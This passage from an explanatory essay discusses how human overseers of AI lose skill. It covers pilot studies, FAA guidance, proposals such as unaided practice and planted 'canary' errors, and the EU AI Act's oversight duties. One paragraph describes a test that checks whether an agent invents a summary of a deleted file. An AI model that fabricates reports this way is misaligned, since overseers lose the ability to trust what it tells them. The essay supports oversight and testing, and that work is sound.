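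The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and made some instruments give false readings. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when the altimeter in front of them was faulty, five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. The pilots usually noticed the faults but were less reliable at diagnosing them and acting in time.

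Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. One explanation is that pilots lose their skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. If so, informating could preserve some skill without taking work away from the machine. But less able pilots may also be more easily distracted, and Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. They also doubted whether people could learn to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

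### How airlines try to keep the skill

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding FAA guidance, advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, and to let the captain judge when conditions are suitable. It also advises airlines to evaluate pilots' manual flying regularly.

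The FAA warns that pilots know many standard exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their real skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the figure.

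This advice draws on studies of accidents and incidents in which pilots managed the flight path poorly. Such studies are good for finding out what goes wrong, but they don't measure how much the recommended practice helps.

Firms that use AI can still learn from how airlines choose what pilots practise. Casner and colleagues thought that steering by hand while following the flight director's commands was probably not enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who retyped an AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it. In both cases, the person does the physical part of the job and the machine does the rest. A programmer who wants to remain able to oversee a coding agent should practise finding faults and deciding how a system ought to behave, but probably doesn't need to practise typing code.

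Airlines also have simulators, which most offices lack. A bank could make a simple one from old loan applications whose outcomes it knows, and an insurer could do the same with old claims.

### Working without the AI

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose similar exercises for people who oversee AI. Workers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, and could rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They collect remedies from earlier research and add a few of their own, but do not test them.

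Regular practice without AI may slow work only modestly. If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 20 and workers do one task in ten without it, the average rises to 24 minutes, and the firm keeps 90% of the time saved. Where the AI is also more accurate than the worker, the firm can have it check the unaided work before it reaches a customer.

It is much less clear how much practice is enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the same rate of decay as before, someone who did one task in ten on their own would end up with a skill of only about 0.05 out of 1. But nobody has fitted that model to real workers, and the pilots in Casner's study kept their manual control with very little practice. A firm that has people do 10% of tasks on their own is guessing at the right amount, which is the problem the FAA has with quotas.

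Colonoscopy offers something close to a trial of rotation, because some doctors have alternated between working with and without AI. Unaided detection fell among the Polish doctors who alternated but not among the Japanese ones, so alternating may help but can't be relied on to prevent a loss of skill. A doctor who expects the AI to come back may also practise less carefully than one who expects to work alone.

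Beginners need something different because they have no skill to maintain. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings apply to pilots who mastered manual flying first, and might not hold if airlines cut back on initial training. A firm could reserve some routine work for juniors, who would finish each case themselves before comparing their answer with the AI's. Balepur's experiment supports this indirectly, since students who wrote most of their own code generally understood it better. But a firm would need to know whether the reserved tasks produce capable reviewers several years later.

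### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest pre-commitment, in which reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing theirs, and it gives them practice in reaching conclusions alone during their ordinary work.

If a radiologist records a diagnosis before seeing each AI reading, the hospital can compare these unaided diagnoses with later test results. It can then see whether the radiologist's accuracy is falling without setting up a separate exam.

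The drawback is that the reviewer does the whole task, so the firm saves little or none of that person's time. This may be acceptable for a scan that takes a few minutes to read. Writing a whole program before looking at the agent's version would be impractical, but a programmer could first list the unusual cases it must handle. In the payment app that charged customers twice, a programmer who had listed "the bank takes the money but its reply gets lost" would have known to test that case.

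Some reviewers will resent the extra step. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like a system less if it reduces their overreliance on AI. A gentler version lets reviewers choose whether and when to see the AI's answer, but the reviewers most dependent on the AI will probably ask for its answer immediately.

### Planting errors

An employer can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many they find. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The software has to remove any canary the reviewer misses before it does harm.

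Planted errors reveal more about how carefully people review than the timing of their reviews does. A reviewer who speeds up may be getting careless or getting better, and one who takes plenty of time may still look at an error without noticing it, as some of Manzey's students did. A planted-error test would show which reviewers miss errors, whether they work quickly or slowly.

Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Suppose each reviewer checks 50 decisions a day and one in 100 contains a planted error. Collecting 100 results would take one reviewer 200 working days, but a team of ten only 20. A firm could therefore spot a fall in the team's catch rate from 80% to 60% within about a month, but would struggle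 to rank individual reviewers fairly.

Some evidence suggests that test cases improve performance as well as measure it. In Epping's field experiment, feedback on test cases helped workers. This evidence is stronger than the support for most of these remedies, but the workers were labelling images themselves, not reviewing an AI's labels.

A high score can also be misleading, because testers can only plant errors they have thought of. Reviewers might catch every wrong total in an AI's invoices and still miss a kind of fraud that neither they nor the testers had imagined. Testers would reduce this problem by basing planted errors on real failures, including those at other firms.

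The AI can be tested in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deleting a file and then asking an agent to summarise it, to see whether it responds that it can't. If it invents a summary, its overseers know not to rely on its reports.

Some readers will think training, practice and legal duties unnecessary because people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent requires the person to authorise a series of actions as they happen. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting may be harder. Their other evidence, which includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, does little to show how overseers will perform after several years.

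### Can AI teach the skill it replaces?

A firm might not need to take the AI away if it could make the AI a better teacher. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with one of two AI tools or with neither. One tool was a chatbot that would supply answers, and the other was a tutor designed to make students work on the problem themselves. All the students then took an exam without AI.

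| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were working very well. The tutor, which is closer to informating, avoided the loss. But its users learned no more than students who had ordinary practice, so their much higher practice scores came from the tutor's help rather than greater skill. The result concerns school mathematics and an older generation of AI, so it would be wrong to expect the same 17% loss elsewhere.

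Workers in another study did seem to learn from AI. The study followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced software that suggested replies during live chats. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the software temporarily stopped working, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

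This would be surprising if automating work always destroyed skill, because the software wrote the agents' replies for them. Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and apply what they learned in the next chat. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and the outages were not part of an experiment.

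The outages show that agents could write better replies alone, but not whether they would notice a bad suggestion. In a third study that Tsipursky describes, 758 knowledge workers did consulting tasks, and AI helped them on the 18 tasks it could do well. On a problem chosen to be beyond the AI's ability, those who used it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. An employer that wants its staff to learn to oversee AI should therefore test them both without the AI and with an AI that is wrong.

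### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and deciding who can get credit. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and stop the system safely. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must usually confirm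 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These requirements mostly concern the AI rather than the work it does. Knowledge of the work, such as how to recognise a bad loan, comes under the deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act.

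A regulator could read "support" in the Act to include enough time for each case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage careful checking, and not letting people oversee decisions they benefit from approving. The Act doesn't spell out either measure. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias, and that the duty to make people aware of this bias is hard to enforce. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the bank decides whether its loan officers get ninety seconds or ten minutes per application.

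Neither set of duties applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that would help firms comply were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

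The EU has meanwhile weakened a related duty that was already in force. Firms used to have to ensure that staff who worked with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required them only to take measures to support it, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every firm and especially burdened small ones. That argument is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

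### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm when people can't provide it. A government agency may justify a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise have adopted by saying that an official reviews every decision. If the official can't recognise the algorithm's mistakes, the rule makes the system look safe without making it safer, and lets the agency blame the official. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea".

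A planning tool from the Santander bank's AI laboratory shows how easily this could happen. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a way to score the risks of automating a role, including the loss of unwritten knowledge. The tool also gives a warning when AI does 80% or more of a process, measured by time. In the paper's example, a loan process with five automated steps triggers the warning. If a regulator requires a human to supervise one of the steps, the warning disappears, even though AI still does 80% of the process. This happens whether the supervisor is an excellent underwriter or has approved everything for years.

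Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then review both.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to a sound system, not in place of one. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet other requirements, and Article 14 is meant particularly for the risks that remain after they have done so. Without a duty to provide human oversight, a firm could also remove the reviewer altogether. And since the law requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", a regulator could refuse to accept a reviewer who only signs things off. EU data protection law provides a precedent. It restricts important decisions made by machines alone, and the World Economic Forum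 notes that regulators have said a token human review is not enough to escape this restriction.

This reply is convincing only if somebody checks whether the oversight works. An inspector who looks only at job descriptions and training certificates will find a named person with the power to override the system, which is the situation Green objects to. The results of planted-error tests could show whether that person actually catches mistakes. Green's proposal and the AI Act are therefore compatible, and a regulator could reasonably treat such results as the evidence that a deployer's overseers are competent.

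Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires measuring an overseer's skill over time. A strict reader could argue that a deployer breaks the law once its overseers lose the necessary competence, but the articles set no test of competence, no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no schedule for checking. Deployers must keep the AI's logs for at least six months, which is too short to reveal a decline over several years, and the logs need not show how well overseers would have done without the AI.

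Casner and colleagues note that US pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity, while the limit for flying by sight without passengers is almost two years, because the thinking skills used in instrument flying fade faster. These limits are based on time since the last flight rather than on skill, so the FAA also wants airlines to evaluate manual flying regularly. The World Economic Forum's article similarly calls for people who oversee AI to have structured practice and demonstrate that they can override the system. A regulator could start by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to test their overseers every year on the same kinds of planted error and keep the results for as long as the system is in use.
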